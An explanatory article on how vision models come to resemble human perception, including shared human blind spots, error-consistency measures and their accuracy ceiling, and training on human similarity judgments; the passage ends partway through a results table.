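# Human-like perception and judgment in AI, and the human errors that come with it

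## What it means for a model to be human-like, and what a blind spot is

An AI model is human-like when its answers, mistakes or inner workings resemble those of people. Some developers aim for this by adjusting a vision model until it groups pictures the way people do, or by rewarding a chatbot for replies that people rate highly. Other models become human-like as a side effect, because people produced nearly everything they learn from, such as captions, doctors' reports, essays and exam answers. Human judgment is usually a good source to learn from, but it contains errors, including some that almost everybody makes and few people notice. A model that learns from people can pick up those errors too.

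In a 2013 experiment, Trafton Drew and colleagues asked 24 radiologists to search five sets of chest CT images (X-ray scans that show the body in thin slices) for lung nodules, small growths that can be early cancers. The researchers had inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, into the last set. Twenty of the 24 radiologists missed it. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024), a review of such studies, reports that eye tracking showed more than half of those who missed the gorilla had looked directly at it. All 25 people in a comparison group without medical training also missed the gorilla. These samples were small, but the result was similar in a later online survey, where only 34 of 699 anesthesiologists and residents reported a gorilla's head hidden in a chest X-ray.

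Psychologists call this inattentional blindness, failing to notice a fully visible but unexpected object while attending to something else. If a company trained a model on those radiologists' reports, what would the model learn to do with the gorilla?

### What a model takes from its labels

A model of this kind is a mathematical function with very many adjustable values, called weights. Training changes the weights until the model's outputs on a set of examples come close to the target answers, so what the model learns depends heavily on where the targets come from. A human label is a person's answer used as the target, such as a radiologist's mark on a scan. An outcome label is a recorded result used instead of an expert's opinion, such as a biopsy result, a win in a game, or a patient's own report of pain. Imitation, also called behavioral cloning, means training a model to reproduce what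 people did in the same situation, such as the words a radiologist dictated after seeing a scan.

None of these is quite the same as the ground truth, which is the correct answer as far as anyone can establish it independently of the judgments under test. Human labels usually match the ground truth, but 20 of the 24 reports on the gorilla scan would leave the animal out, and so would a model that fitted the reports well. The model's test scores would not reveal this error if the test labels came from the same radiologists.

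*The invisible breast cancer* (Williams, Carrigan and colleagues, 2021) used a real disease instead of a gorilla in the lung. Fifty radiologists were asked to mark every lung nodule in a series of scans, the last of which also contained a breast mass 9.1 cm across. Thirty-three missed the mass, and years of experience did not predict who would detect it. When 30 other radiologists were given the same scan with a checklist of possible findings that included "a breast mass", only one missed it.

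The image was the same both times, so the label depended on the question. A developer who collects labels by asking for nodules will get a record that shows only nodules for this patient. Hults and colleagues point out that the mass lay outside the chest wall, while the radiologists were looking for nodules inside it, which may partly explain why so many missed it. A model trained on the radiologists' marks learns the same thing whatever the reason for the miss.

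There is also a gap between what people take in and what they report. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* (Nartker, Firestone and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of online experiments with about 25,000 participants. In the first, people judged which arm of a cross was longer, and on one trial a red line appeared unexpectedly to the left or right. Afterwards, 28.6% of participants said they had noticed nothing unusual. The researchers then asked these people to guess which side the line had been on, and 63.6% got it right, compared with the 50% expected from blind guessing. This group result can't tell us what any one person saw, but it suggests that "missed" in these studies often means "not reported", a difference that is lost when the label records only the "no".

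### Random error, shared error and blind spots

Some human errors are more likely than others to end up in a model. Suppose four radiologists measure a 10 mm nodule at 7, 8, 8 and 9 mm. Their average is 8 mm, which is 2 mm too small, perhaps because they all learned to leave out the nodule's faint rim. This 2 mm is the shared error, the part of human error that goes in the same direction across people. The remaining differences from the average (−1, 0, 0 and +1 mm) are random error, which varies from person to person or from day to day. Averaging cancels the random error but not the shared error, however many radiologists with the same habit are included.

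In practice, people's leanings partly overlap. In *Decision System Engineering*, Arbuzov (2026) calculates how much a panel helps in that case. If the judges' lasting leanings have a correlation of ρ, *k* judges reduce the part that varies between people only as much as *k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)ρ] independent judges would. A leaning that all the judges fully share does not shrink at all. For twelve judges with similar training and a correlation of 0.9, the formula gives 12 / 10.9, or about 1.1 judges, while the noise that changes from one occasion to the next falls to 0.29 of a single judge's. The panel's answers become much steadier but hardly any more correct. This is a problem because most people would check for steadiness.

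A majority vote can even make an error more likely, if most readers make it. Suppose each reader has a one-in-six chance of missing a certain faint nodule, independently of the others. A majority vote among five readers will then miss it less than 4% of the time. But about five readers in six missed the gorilla, and a majority vote among five such readers would miss it about 96% of the time, because the vote discards the few correct reports.

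A blind spot is an error that most people, or most experts, make in the same way and do not notice. If radiologists know that a certain type of scan hides small nodules, they can order a different scan, so this shared limit is not a blind spot. When people do have a blind spot, the usual safeguard of asking a second person tends to produce the same wrong answer.

Some blind spots come from the eye, which cannot register ultraviolet light or very faint differences in gray. Others come from assumptions built into perception, such as the assumption that light falls from above, which usually help but occasionally produce illusions. The blind spot in the gorilla study comes from attention. Missing knowledge also causes blind spots, since no doctor will report a sign of disease that medicine has not yet described. Social bias is another cause. A hiring panel may share a preference for one kind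 of applicant, and because its members agree with one another, the preference can't be detected from their scores.

### Three ways of being human-like

Whether a model has people's blind spots depends partly on what "human-like" means. It can mean that the model gives the same answers as people, makes the same mistakes, or works in a similar way internally. These are easy to confuse, and none of them guarantees the others.

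Giving the same answers as people is the weakest evidence that a model is human-like. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, a 2021 benchmark study, gives the example of two observers who are each right 95% of the time. On 100 photographs, each gets five wrong. Even if they never fail on the same photograph, they still agree on which are easy and which are hard in 90 of the 100 cases, because both are usually right.

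Error consistency measures how much two observers' mistakes overlap, beyond the agreement expected by chance. Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, applied it to 45 vision models that had to name objects from their filled-in silhouettes. Thirty-four of the models were more accurate than the human observers, but only four of those 34 matched the level of error consistency found between people. LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small model with downloadable weights, never reached human accuracy, yet its errors were the most human-like of any open model in the test. Being human-like on one task also did not carry over well to others. Models that grouped colors as people do were often unremarkable at picking the odd object out of three.

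The last sense of "human-like" concerns a model's representations, the internal numerical descriptions it forms of its inputs. Researchers can check whether things that people judge to be similar have representations that are close together. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) reports that larger models trained on ImageNet, a big collection of labeled photographs, classified images more accurately but did not consistently come closer to human similarity judgments.

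It is also impossible to infer a model's inner workings from its behavior alone. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) gives the example of Quicksort and Mergesort, two procedures for sorting a list that take different steps but always produce the same output. The paper therefore treats similar errors as necessary for a similar strategy, but not sufficient to prove one.

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, show how much freedom there is, using a very simple network. Its first layer multiplies the input *x* by a table of weights *W*₁, which gives the representation *h* = *W*₁*x*. The second layer multiplies *h* by another table, *W*₂, to give the answer. Now take any invertible table *Q* (one whose effect another table, *Q*⁻¹, can undo). Replace *W*₁ with *QW*₁ and *W*₂ with *W*₂*Q*⁻¹. The answer is

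*W*₂*Q*⁻¹*QW*₁*x* = *W*₂*W*₁*x*,

the same as before for every input, although every representation has changed from *h* to *Qh*. Braun and colleagues had a network learn where items belong in a hierarchy, and they could choose weights for which the items' representations formed the shape of an elephant without any change in the answers. It also works the other way around: keep *W*₁, change *W*₂, and the same representations lead to different answers.

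This freedom is limited, because networks that have to keep working when random noise disturbs their weights must use representations that reflect the task. A resemblance between a model's representations and a person's can therefore still be informative, but it has to be measured separately.

A machine version of the gorilla study shows why the distinction matters. In *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, Shin (2026) pasted a yellow star or a translucent disc onto 12 chest images and showed them to four models that accept both pictures and text. OpenAI's GPT-4o never mentioned the star when told to count the pairs of ribs, but nearly always did when told to describe everything. Two models from Anthropic mentioned the star about half the time while counting. All four models are old, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current ones.

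The models were following instructions, but as Shin points out, so were the people in the original experiments. The parallel seems right as far as behavior goes, but Shin expects the cause to differ because these models do not have the human bottleneck in attention. Here the instruction probably narrows what the model reports, whereas in people it also affects what they notice. A remedy that works on radiologists would therefore need separate testing on the model.

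### Two hopes that pull in different directions

One hope is that human-like models will be more robust and easier to understand. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) compared people and models on distorted images and found that people's accuracy varied less across types of distortion. People's errors also overlapped more with other people's than with almost any model's, which suggests that models rely on different visual features. If a model relied on the features people use, distortions that people handle well should cause it fewer errors, and people could more easily predict the errors it still made. Some jobs also require a model to make the mistakes people make. Athreya and Malladi note that designers have begun to test charts on vision models in place of human viewers. A model that can distinguish two colors the audience confuses may approve a chart the audience will misread.

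The other hope is that models will do better than people, which requires them to judge some cases differently. A model that gave the same answer as the best radiologist on every scan would be exactly as accurate as that radiologist, so a more accurate model has to disagree with the radiologist on some scans.

*Validation, comparison, and combination of algorithms for automatic detection of pulmonary nodules* (Setio, Traverso and colleagues, 2016) describes such disagreements in LUNA16, a public contest for nodule-finding software. Four radiologists had marked each of the 888 scans. Together they marked 2,290 nodules, but all four agreed on only 777. The organizers used the 1,186 nodules marked by at least three radiologists as the ones the software should find. Four expert readers then judged 127 of the spots where the software had reported a nodule and none of the radiologists had. Of these,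 108 were accepted as nodules by at least one reader and 41 by all four.

Software that learned largely from radiologists' marks found nodules that four radiologists had missed, and the contest's scoring had counted those finds as false alarms. This evidence is limited because the new verdicts were also human opinions, with no biopsy to confirm them, and because it is easier to recognize a nodule when someone points to it than to find it in a whole scan. The software's advantage was also narrow, since its training targets were all nodules and would not have taught it to report a breast mass.

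The two hopes can be compatible. The four models that stood out in Athreya and Malladi's silhouette test were more accurate than people, yet tended to fail on the silhouettes that people found hard. Each silhouette has a known correct answer, though, and the observers did not all get the same ones wrong. Blind spots are harder because a model can be right only by disagreeing with nearly everyone who might check its answer.

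## Matching human mistakes, and what it costs in accuracy

Error consistency compares a person and a model item by item. They agree on an item when both are right or both are wrong, and the formula takes out the agreement that luck alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement depends on how accurate the person and the model each are. If the person is right on a share *a*₁ of the pictures, the model is right on a share *a*₂, and their errors are unrelated, then both will be right on *a*₁*a*₂ of the pictures and both wrong on (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂). Expected agreement is the sum of these two shares. If each is right 72% of the time, it is 0.52 + 0.08, or about 0.60. If they actually agree on 76 pictures out of 100, κ (kappa) is about 0.40. A κ of 1 means that they fail on exactly the same pictures, and 0 means that their errors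 overlap only as much as expected by chance.

Geirhos and colleagues kept "error" in the name of their measure, error consistency, even though it also counts shared correct answers, because the few items that an accurate observer gets wrong are the most informative.

Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, interpret κ using a model that copies the person's result, right or wrong, on some fraction of the pictures. On the rest, the model is right or wrong at random, with the same accuracy as the person. κ equals the fraction copied, so a κ of 0.40 is the overlap you would get from copying on 40% of the pictures. κ depends only on whether each answer is right or wrong, so if a person calls a bear a dog and the model calls it an oven, that counts as agreement.

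### The ceiling on error consistency

κ can't reach 1 when the two accuracies differ. Suppose a person gets 72 of 100 pictures right and a model gets 95. The model makes only five errors. Even if all five fall on pictures that the person also got wrong, there are 23 others that the person got wrong and the model got right. Observed agreement can never exceed 1 − |*a*₁ − *a*₂|, which here is 0.77. Expected agreement is 0.698, so κ is at most about 0.24. A model that is right 99% of the time can reach only about 0.05, while a model at 72% can reach 1.

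For a model that is more accurate than the person, the ceiling works out to

2*a*₁(1 − *a*₂) / (*a*₁ + *a*₂ − 2*a*₁*a*₂).

The model's error rate, 1 − *a*₂, multiplies the top line, so the ceiling falls to zero as the model approaches perfection.

This is just arithmetic and would apply to two students taking the same exam, so it isn't evidence of how the model processes pictures. A model with 99% accuracy and a κ of 0.05 might use the same visual features as people but more reliably, or it might use completely different ones.

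The ceiling also makes some comparisons unfair. Klein and colleagues point out that in the best-known benchmark of this kind, people were about as accurate as one another, while models often differed a lot from people in accuracy. Pairs of people would therefore tend to get higher scores than pairs of a person and a model, even before anyone considers which pictures each got wrong.

### Blurring the pictures

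That benchmark is called model-vs-human. Each participant saw a picture for 200 milliseconds, followed by a patch of noise that interrupted further visual processing, and then chose one of 16 categories such as bear, boat or clock. Most of the pictures were distorted, for example by noise, low contrast or false colors, and others were sketches or silhouettes. People were right 72% of the time on average, and their error consistency with one another was 0.43.

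For a while the most human-like model on this test was Imagen, an image generator that researchers had turned into a classifier. Its error consistency with people was 0.31. In 2023, Priyank Jaini, Kevin Clark and Robert Geirhos suggested that this might be because Imagen had learned to produce pictures instead of only labeling them. This mattered for theories of human vision too, because some of them hold that the brain relies on an internal model that generates what it expects to see.

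Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, found a much simpler explanation. Imagen shrinks every picture to 64 × 64 pixels before processing it, which removes fine detail. The researchers also removed fine detail from the test pictures they gave OpenCLIP, a model that learned to match pictures with captions and has no generative training. They did this without retraining the model, and compared its answers with people's answers to the sharp pictures.

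| Observer | Error consistency with people | Accuracy | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (average) | 0.43 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Imagen | 0.31 | 0.71 | 0.99 |
| OpenCLIP, original pictures | 0.28 | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| OpenCLIP, pictures shrunk to 64 × 64 | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| OpenCLIP, blurred pictures | 0.37 | 0.72 | 0.96 |

Researchers measure shape bias with pictures that combine the outline of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. Shape bias is the share of decisions that follow the outline, among those that follow either the outline or the texture. Blurring a picture destroys much of its texture, so the model has to use the outline.

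Shrinking the pictures made the errors of OpenCLIP, an ordinary classifier, more human-like than Imagen's, so generative training isn't necessary for human-like errors. The experiment doesn't rule out that generative training also helped Imagen a little, because it changed only OpenCLIP's input. But the earlier argument, which drew conclusions about the human brain from Imagen, now has little support.

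Blur may make a model's mistakes more human because it resembles the filtering in human vision. The eye and the early stages of the visual system transmit some levels of detail better than others, and during a short glance they favor coarse patterns. Vision scientists describe this with the contrast sensitivity function, which gives the faintest contrast a person can detect at each level of detail. Wolff and colleagues calculated this function for a 200-millisecond exposure and found that a blur about 2.5 pixels wide came closest to it. The same width gave the highest error consistency. Filtering the pictures with the human function itself gave an error consistency of 0.365, almost as high as the best blur.

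They also used an optimizer to design a filter that maximized error consistency, and it too kept mainly the coarse patterns. That filter reached 0.38, but the true figure may be slightly lower because they fitted and tested it on the same pictures. The likely explanation is that the unblurred model was using detail that people had not received in a fifth of a second. Without that detail, the model gave six fewer correct answers per hundred.

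The gain does not seem to come only from a higher ceiling. Blurring did raise the ceiling, because it brought the model's accuracy down to the human level. If we treat the average accuracies as coming from a single test, the ceiling rose from 0.84 to 1. (The benchmark actually averages κ over many conditions, some with larger gaps in accuracy, so the real limits are lower.) But the unblurred model scored only 0.28, so it had plenty of room to become more human-like without losing any accuracy. The comparison with Imagen also suggests that accuracy isn't the whole explanation, since Imagen was almost exactly as accurate as the blurred OpenCLIP but its error consistency was 0.06 lower.

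### The accuracy frontier

Wolff and colleagues also worked out the best score that any model could get on this benchmark. For a model with accuracy *p* and a person with accuracy *q* who are both right on a share *r* of the pictures, the formula for κ becomes

κ = 2(*r* − *pq*) / (*p* + *q* − 2*pq*).

Once *p* is fixed, only *r* can change. The best a model can do is to be right on the pictures that most people got right and wrong on the others. So the researchers ranked the pictures in each condition by how well people did on them, marked the top *k* as correct, and tried every value of *k*. (OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro derived this solution.)

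The highest possible error consistency with people was 0.674, reached by a hypothetical model with an accuracy of 0.67, which means it got about a third of the pictures wrong. This maximum is below 1 because people fail on different pictures, so no single set of answers can match them all. It is above the 0.43 found between people because the hypothetical model follows the group, while each real person also makes errors of their own. As accuracy rises above 0.67, the maximum falls, reaching zero when the model is always right.

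Wolff and colleagues think the conflict is more than arithmetic, because a machine with superhuman accuracy "is bound to use features that humans do not use". I think that claim is too strong, because it holds for errors that people share but not for random ones. A majority vote among the participants would remove many individual slips and would probably be more accurate than most of them, using only human vision. A model could beat individual people in the same way. But to be right about a picture that everybody gets wrong, it has to use information in the picture that people did not.

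### Mixing generative and discriminative training

Imagen and OpenCLIP differ in size, design and training data, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of generative training. Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, kept all of these fixed and changed only the training goal. They used a kind of network that can do both jobs. For a picture *x* and a label *y*, its output defines a joint probability, which splits into two parts:

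log *p*(*x*, *y*) = log *p*(*y* | *x*) + log *p*(*x*)

The discriminative term, log *p*(*y* | *x*), is high when the network gives the picture the right label. The generative term, log *p*(*x*), is high when the network treats real pictures as likely. The researchers weighted the generative term by α and the discriminative term by 1 − α, and rescaled them so that both had a similar influence on training. They trained 11 networks, with α going from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1.

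A mixture was the best network on all six comparisons with people. The best α was about 0.3 for relying on the same parts of a picture as people, and about 0.8 for reproducing how people's answers spread across labels on ambiguous photographs. It was around 0.5 or 0.6 for the other four, including error consistency on the model-vs-human pictures. On those pictures, the mixtures' errors were still less human-like than Imagen's. The mixtures' shape bias reached nearly 0.7, compared with about 0.96 for people.

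The gains did not always come at the expense of other scores. On a test of whether people can see any difference between two image patches, the network with α = 0.6 scored 57.5%, just behind the best conventional classifier at 58.4%. The same network did best at choosing which of two distorted patches looks closer to an original. In this study, "best" means closest to the human reference on each benchmark's scores, not most accurate, although the scores for the distorted photographs include accuracy.

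Some of these wins were also easy, because at α = 1 the network never learns to name anything. Its labels are essentially random, so any mixture should beat it on a naming task. The comparison with α = 0 is more informative, and so is the test of gloss (how shiny a surface looks), where the researchers fitted a separate classifier to the purely generative network. An earlier study had found that a generative network predicted people's judgments of gloss better than a discriminative one did. But with the design held constant, the purely discriminative network did better than the purely generative one, and an equal mixture did better than both. Most settings had only two training runs, so the exact best values of α are uncertain.

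These results are compatible with the blur experiment. Networks don't need a generative goal to make human-like errors, but a partly generative goal can make their errors more human-like when everything else is equal. It may help for a similar reason that blur does. When Chang Ortega and colleagues used the more generative networks to adjust a picture toward what the network treated as more likely, fine texture faded and the overall shape remained.

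### Mild and severe distortion

An average over a whole benchmark hides how difficult the pictures were. The settings for different distortions are also hard to compare, since nobody knows how much noise is equivalent to a given amount of blur. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* solves this by using people's accuracy as the common scale. It first converts each accuracy *a* to ln(*a* / (1 − *a*)), which spreads out values near 100%. The difficulty score is then

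Δ = (mean for distorted pictures − mean for undistorted pictures) / standard deviation for undistorted pictures.

On undistorted pictures, the converted accuracies averaged 2.14 (about 89% correct), with a standard deviation of 0.28. A distortion that lowers people's accuracy to 70% has a converted value of 0.85, so its score is about −4.6. By score, the pictures fell into four groups: almost undistorted, mildly distorted, severely distorted, and so distorted that people were guessing. The researchers left the last group out of their model rankings because agreement between guesses means little.

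The ranking of 31 models by how human-like their errors were depended on how badly the pictures were distorted. With mild distortion, convolutional networks, which build up a picture from small neighboring patches, had more human-like errors than vision transformers, which can relate distant parts of the picture directly. With severe distortion the order reversed, and under heavy blur or noise the convolutional networks' error consistency with people fell almost to zero. Models trained on both pictures and text did well at both levels of distortion. A developer who tested only on mildly distorted pictures could therefore choose a model whose errors stop resembling people's when the distortion is severe.

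People's errors also changed as the distortion increased. With mild distortion, people tended to fail on the same pictures, so the picture largely determined the error. With severe distortion, errors depended more on the person and random error made up more of the total, so there was less of a common human pattern for a model to match.

The study also measured whether people and models gave the same wrong answer. At low contrast they often failed on the same pictures but chose different labels. A high κ in that condition would mislead someone trying to predict which wrong label a person will choose.

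### How reliable the measurements are

All of this rests on few observers. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* used the answers of four people per condition, and the full model-vs-human data typically has four to six. Individuals also differ a lot. Among the ten observers in Athreya and Malladi's silhouette test, κ between two people ranged from 0.15 to 0.81.

κ is also noisy, because a handful of pictures can shift it. Klein and colleagues simulated pairs of observers with a true κ of 0.5. Even with 400 pictures, the 95% confidence interval was about 0.2 wide, roughly the size of the gap between people and models that the benchmark had reported. They then repeatedly resampled the benchmark's data for 52 models. People were still clearly more consistent with one another than with models, but no model's interval was separate from its neighbors'. On Brain-Score, a public ranking that uses the same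 data, any of the top ten models except the leader could have been second. Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 pictures per observer and an accuracy of around 75%, since observers who are nearly always right leave too few errors to compare.

Short exposures are one way to get enough errors. Wolff and colleagues expect that with more time people would make fewer mistakes, and that a larger share of those mistakes would come from lapses of attention and slips of the hand. But this may apply mainly to easy tasks. *HumanVQA* (2026) had people answer questions about pictures under different viewing conditions. A participant's κ with the other participants was 0.37 and 0.39 in the two brief conditions, but 0.51 and 0.63 in the other two. The best κ for any model in any condition was about 0.4, so whether models come close to humans depends heavily on how long the people had to look.

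The short exposure also limits what we can learn about blind spots from these results. Someone who sees a noisy picture of a bear for a fifth of a second and mistakes it for a dog might correct the mistake on a second look. A model that matches people on this benchmark makes the errors people make at a glance, but it might or might not make the errors people still make after checking carefully.

### Whether more accurate models are less human-like

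Several studies have found that image classifiers became less human-like as they became more accurate. Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022), in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, compared 84 networks with maps of the image regions that people had marked as important for recognizing an object. For each network, they mapped the pixels that most affected its answer and correlated that map with the human one. They divided the result by the correlation between groups of people, so a score of 100% means that a network matches people as well as people match one another.

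DenseNet121 had the best match, at only 38%. Among networks more accurate than DenseNet121, the match got worse as accuracy rose. ConvNext, the most accurate at 85.8%, had a match of 22%. Lower accuracy didn't always mean a better match, though, since BagNet33 also scored 22% with an accuracy of only 63%. Fel and colleagues found the same pattern in a second set of maps and in an experiment where 199 people tried to recognize animals from partly hidden pictures. The decline wasn't inevitable, because they also developed a training method that improved both accuracy and the match.

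Hernández-Cámara, Jaén-Lorites and colleagues (2025), in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Humans?*, found a similar decline with a different measure. They gave vision transformers pairs of original and distorted images and checked whether the distance between a model's representations of the two images followed people's ratings of how visible the distortion was. Larger models matched the ratings less well, as did models that had seen each training image more often. More accurate classifiers also generally matched them less well.

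The ceiling on κ can't explain either result, because both studies used rank correlations instead, which have no built-in penalty for accuracy. A perfect classifier could in principle rely on exactly the regions that people marked. The 2025 result may have a fairly harmless cause. Stronger data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of images, also reduced the match. It teaches a classifier to ignore changes that don't affect the label, but people rating image quality are supposed to notice those changes. A model can therefore get worse at judging damage to a picture while staying just as human-like at recognizing what is in it.

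Results that do use κ are more mixed. On the silhouettes, people were right 72% of the time and had an average κ of 0.489 with one another. Most of the models that beat people's accuracy fell short of that κ, with a median of 78% of the human level. But across all 45 models, more accurate models tended to make somewhat more human-like errors, with a rank correlation of 0.38 between accuracy and κ. This is probably partly because very weak models fail on pictures that people find easy, so improving them brings them closer to people at first.

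Athreya and Malladi also show that κ depends on the covariance between the model's success on each picture and the share of people who got that picture right. Two models can both beat people and still differ greatly in this covariance. The correlation between the model's successes and people's was 0.53 for SigLIP, a model trained on pictures and captions, and 0.81 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

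The ceiling therefore accounts for little of the decline measured so far, but it will matter more as models improve. The most human-like models on the silhouettes had a κ between 0.54 and 0.59. People get 72% of the silhouettes right, so a model that gets more than about 86% right must have a κ below 0.59, even if its remaining mistakes are all on the silhouettes that people find hardest.

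## Training vision models on human similarity and attention judgments

Researchers can also train a vision model to be human-aligned, meaning that its similarity judgments, attention or mistakes resemble people's. The training data may be people's labels, their judgments of which pictures look alike, or the parts of a picture they click on. These kinds of data carry different information, so they improve different tasks.

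### Labels that keep human disagreement

The simplest method changes only the labels. A standard data set gives every picture one label, even if people disagree about it. Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, collected 511,400 answers for the 10,000 test pictures of CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten categories such as cat, deer and truck. That is about 51 answers per picture. If 36 people see a cat and 15 see a dog, the target becomes 71% cat and 29% dog. Researchers call this a soft label. For a picture *x*, training then minimizes

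−Σ *p*(human answers *c* | *x*) log *p*(model answers *c* | *x*),

summed over the categories *c*. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the shares of people who gave each answer, so a model that is certain about an ambiguous picture pays a penalty even if its first choice is right.

Peterson and colleagues trained eight convolutional networks in this way and compared them with the same networks trained on single labels. Average accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 83.5% to 84.5%. On pictures of related animals and objects that were missing from the training data, such as an ibex in place of a deer, it rose from 49.4% to 51.4%. The networks also became much less confident in their wrong answers but only slightly less confident in their right ones.

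Soft labels of any kind could produce part of this effect, so the researchers compared the human labels with mixup, which blends pairs of pictures and their labels. They concluded that human disagreement itself helps, but their results only partly support this. For the DenseNet network, the human labels gave a lower loss on newly collected photographs (0.40 against 0.43), while mixup gave a lower loss on the original CIFAR-10 labels (0.13 against 0.17).

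Soft labels make use of random errors. If some people mistake a cat for a dog, the picture probably does look a bit like a dog, which a single label would not show. But if all 51 people make the same mistake, the soft label assigns full probability to the wrong class, just as a single wrong label would.

### Odd-one-out choices and AligNet

People can also say which pictures belong together. In the odd-one-out task, they see three pictures and pick the one that fits least. A collection called THINGS has about 4.7 million such choices, covering pictures of 1,854 objects.

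A model can do the same task with its representations. It multiplies the representations *x*ᵢ and *x*ⱼ entry by entry and adds up the products to get the similarity of pictures *i* and *j*, *S*ᵢⱼ = *x*ᵢ · *x*ⱼ. The odd one out is the picture that isn't in the most similar pair. The probability of picking a picture is the exponential of the similarity between the other two, divided by the sum of the exponentials for all three pairs. If the similarities are 2 for dog and fish, 1 for dog and teapot, and 0 for fish and teapot, the model picks the teapot with a probability of 67%, the fish with 24% and the dog with 9%.

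*Human alignment of neural network representations* reports that applying the same linear transformation, a table of weights, to every representation can make these choices much more human-like, including on pictures not used to fit it. In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) turned this into a method for retraining whole models, called AligNet.

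They start with a teacher, a large version of SigLIP, and fit a transformation *x*′ = *Wx* + *b* to the THINGS choices. The target for each triplet is a set of probabilities *p*, which a statistical model estimates from people's answers. If *q* stands for the teacher's probabilities, the loss is

Σ *p* log(*p* / *q*),

which is zero when the two sets are equal. A penalty keeps *W* close to a table that would only rescale the representations. This lets the transformation bring dogs closer to fish without scrambling the differences between breeds of dog.

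The teacher then replaces the human participants. The researchers sort its representations of ImageNet photographs into clusters, pick two photographs from one cluster and one from another, and record the teacher's probabilities for the three possible answers. They can make as many of these triplets as they want, but no person has judged any of them. They then train other models, the students, to match the teacher's probabilities. The loss has the same form as before, plus a penalty for moving the student's weights far from their starting values.

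This mainly changes the broad layout of the student's representations. In one ordinary classifier, lizards were close to some plants and fruits that had similar textures, colors or backgrounds. After this training, the lizards were close to other animals.

Muttenthaler and colleagues tested the students on new odd-one-out choices from 473 people. When the three pictures came from very different categories, the original models matched the majority answer on 36% to 57% of triplets, where guessing would give 33%. After training, they all scored between 65.7% and 68.6%. The models' uncertainty also became more human-like, as its correlation with people's response times on these triplets rose from at most 0.18 to about 0.5. The gains were smaller for fine distinctions within a category, where the best students reached 62.9%.

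The students also got better at ordinary tasks. Given one labeled example per category, they classified pictures more accurately in 32 of 40 comparisons, and the accuracy of one model, DINOv2, rose to 2.7 times its earlier level on a set of pet photographs. Every model improved on BREEDS, which tests distribution shift by drawing the test pictures from different subgroups of a category than the training pictures. Accuracy also rose by up to 9.5 percentage points on ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs that models often get wrong and people find easier. MPI CBS's *When AI “thinks” like us* (2025), a press release about the work, says the models show "no loss in performance". This slightly overstates the result, since eight of the 40 one-example comparisons showed no improvement.

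In the same release, Andrew Lampinen of Google DeepMind describes the models as more human-like "and therefore more interpretable". This needs a separate test, because a higher similarity score can't establish that people understand the model better. In *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?*, Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026) measured how well people could predict where a feature inside a model would respond in a new picture. They found that features were consistently harder to predict in self-supervised models (which learn without labels) and large general-purpose models than in ordinary classifiers. AligNet retrains models of these kinds, so there is room to make their features more predictable.

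### How a model can agree with people more than they agree with each other

On the triplets from very different categories, people matched the majority answer only 61.9% of the time, less often than the AligNet students did. This difference is mostly a result of random error, so it doesn't show that the models' judgments are more human-like than people's.

The student models matched the majority answer on 68.6% of the triplets, which is far from the maximum. Suppose that on every triplet 62 people in 100 choose the most popular answer. An average person then matches the majority 62% of the time. A model that always gave the most popular answer would match it every time, although it would still agree with a randomly chosen person only 62% of the time. The comparison also favored the models slightly, because Muttenthaler and colleagues compared each person with the majority of the other participants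 but each model with the majority of all participants, which is a steadier target.

This measure counts any habit that most people share as correct. Similarity judgments have no ground truth to compare that habit with, because no measurement can establish whether a fish is really more like a dog than like a teapot. A high score shows that the model has learned the common opinion, whether or not that opinion is a good one.

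A model may not need these judgments to learn the broad structure. In *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models*, Mehta and Bonner (2026) trained networks from scratch to sort ImageNet photographs into a handful of very broad classes. To make the classes, they found the directions in which an existing network's representations of the photographs varied most, then split the photographs in half along each direction, so that three splits gave eight classes. Networks trained on as few as eight classes matched the THINGS similarity judgments better than the same networks trained on the usual 1,000 categories. They also did better than every other model in the comparison, including CLIP, the forerunner of OpenCLIP.

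These classes may contain some human knowledge from the existing networks, but the researchers saw a similar pattern when they defined broad classes by hand or took them from a dictionary of word meanings. Still, training on eight classes doesn't reward a network for telling a robin from a sparrow, and matching people's broad sense of similarity is much easier than learning all the distinctions they see.

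### Comparing versions of the same scene

DreamSim, which Stephanie Fu and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a different kind of similarity. Its data set, NIGHTS, has roughly 20,000 examples, each with a computer-generated reference picture and two variations. People chose the variation that looked more like the reference. All three pictures usually show the same kind of thing but differ in pose, layout, color or number of objects. NIGHTS includes only examples on which all six to ten raters agreed. This removes most of the random error, but it would keep errors caused by a blind spot that all the raters share.

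Sundaram, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *When Does Perceptual Alignment Benefit Vision Representations?*, trained several existing models on these choices and then tested them on other tasks. The distance *d* between two pictures is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their representations. If people preferred variation 1 over variation 0, the loss is

max(0, 0.05 − (*d*₀ − *d*₁)).

With distances of 0.30 and 0.28, the model already ranks the two pictures as people do, but the gap is only 0.02, so the loss is 0.03. Training decreases the preferred picture's distance and increases the other's until the gap reaches 0.05, when the loss becomes zero and the example stops affecting training.

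The table gives some of the results. DINO and its successor DINOv2 are models that learned from pictures without labels.

| Task and measure | Model | Before | After |
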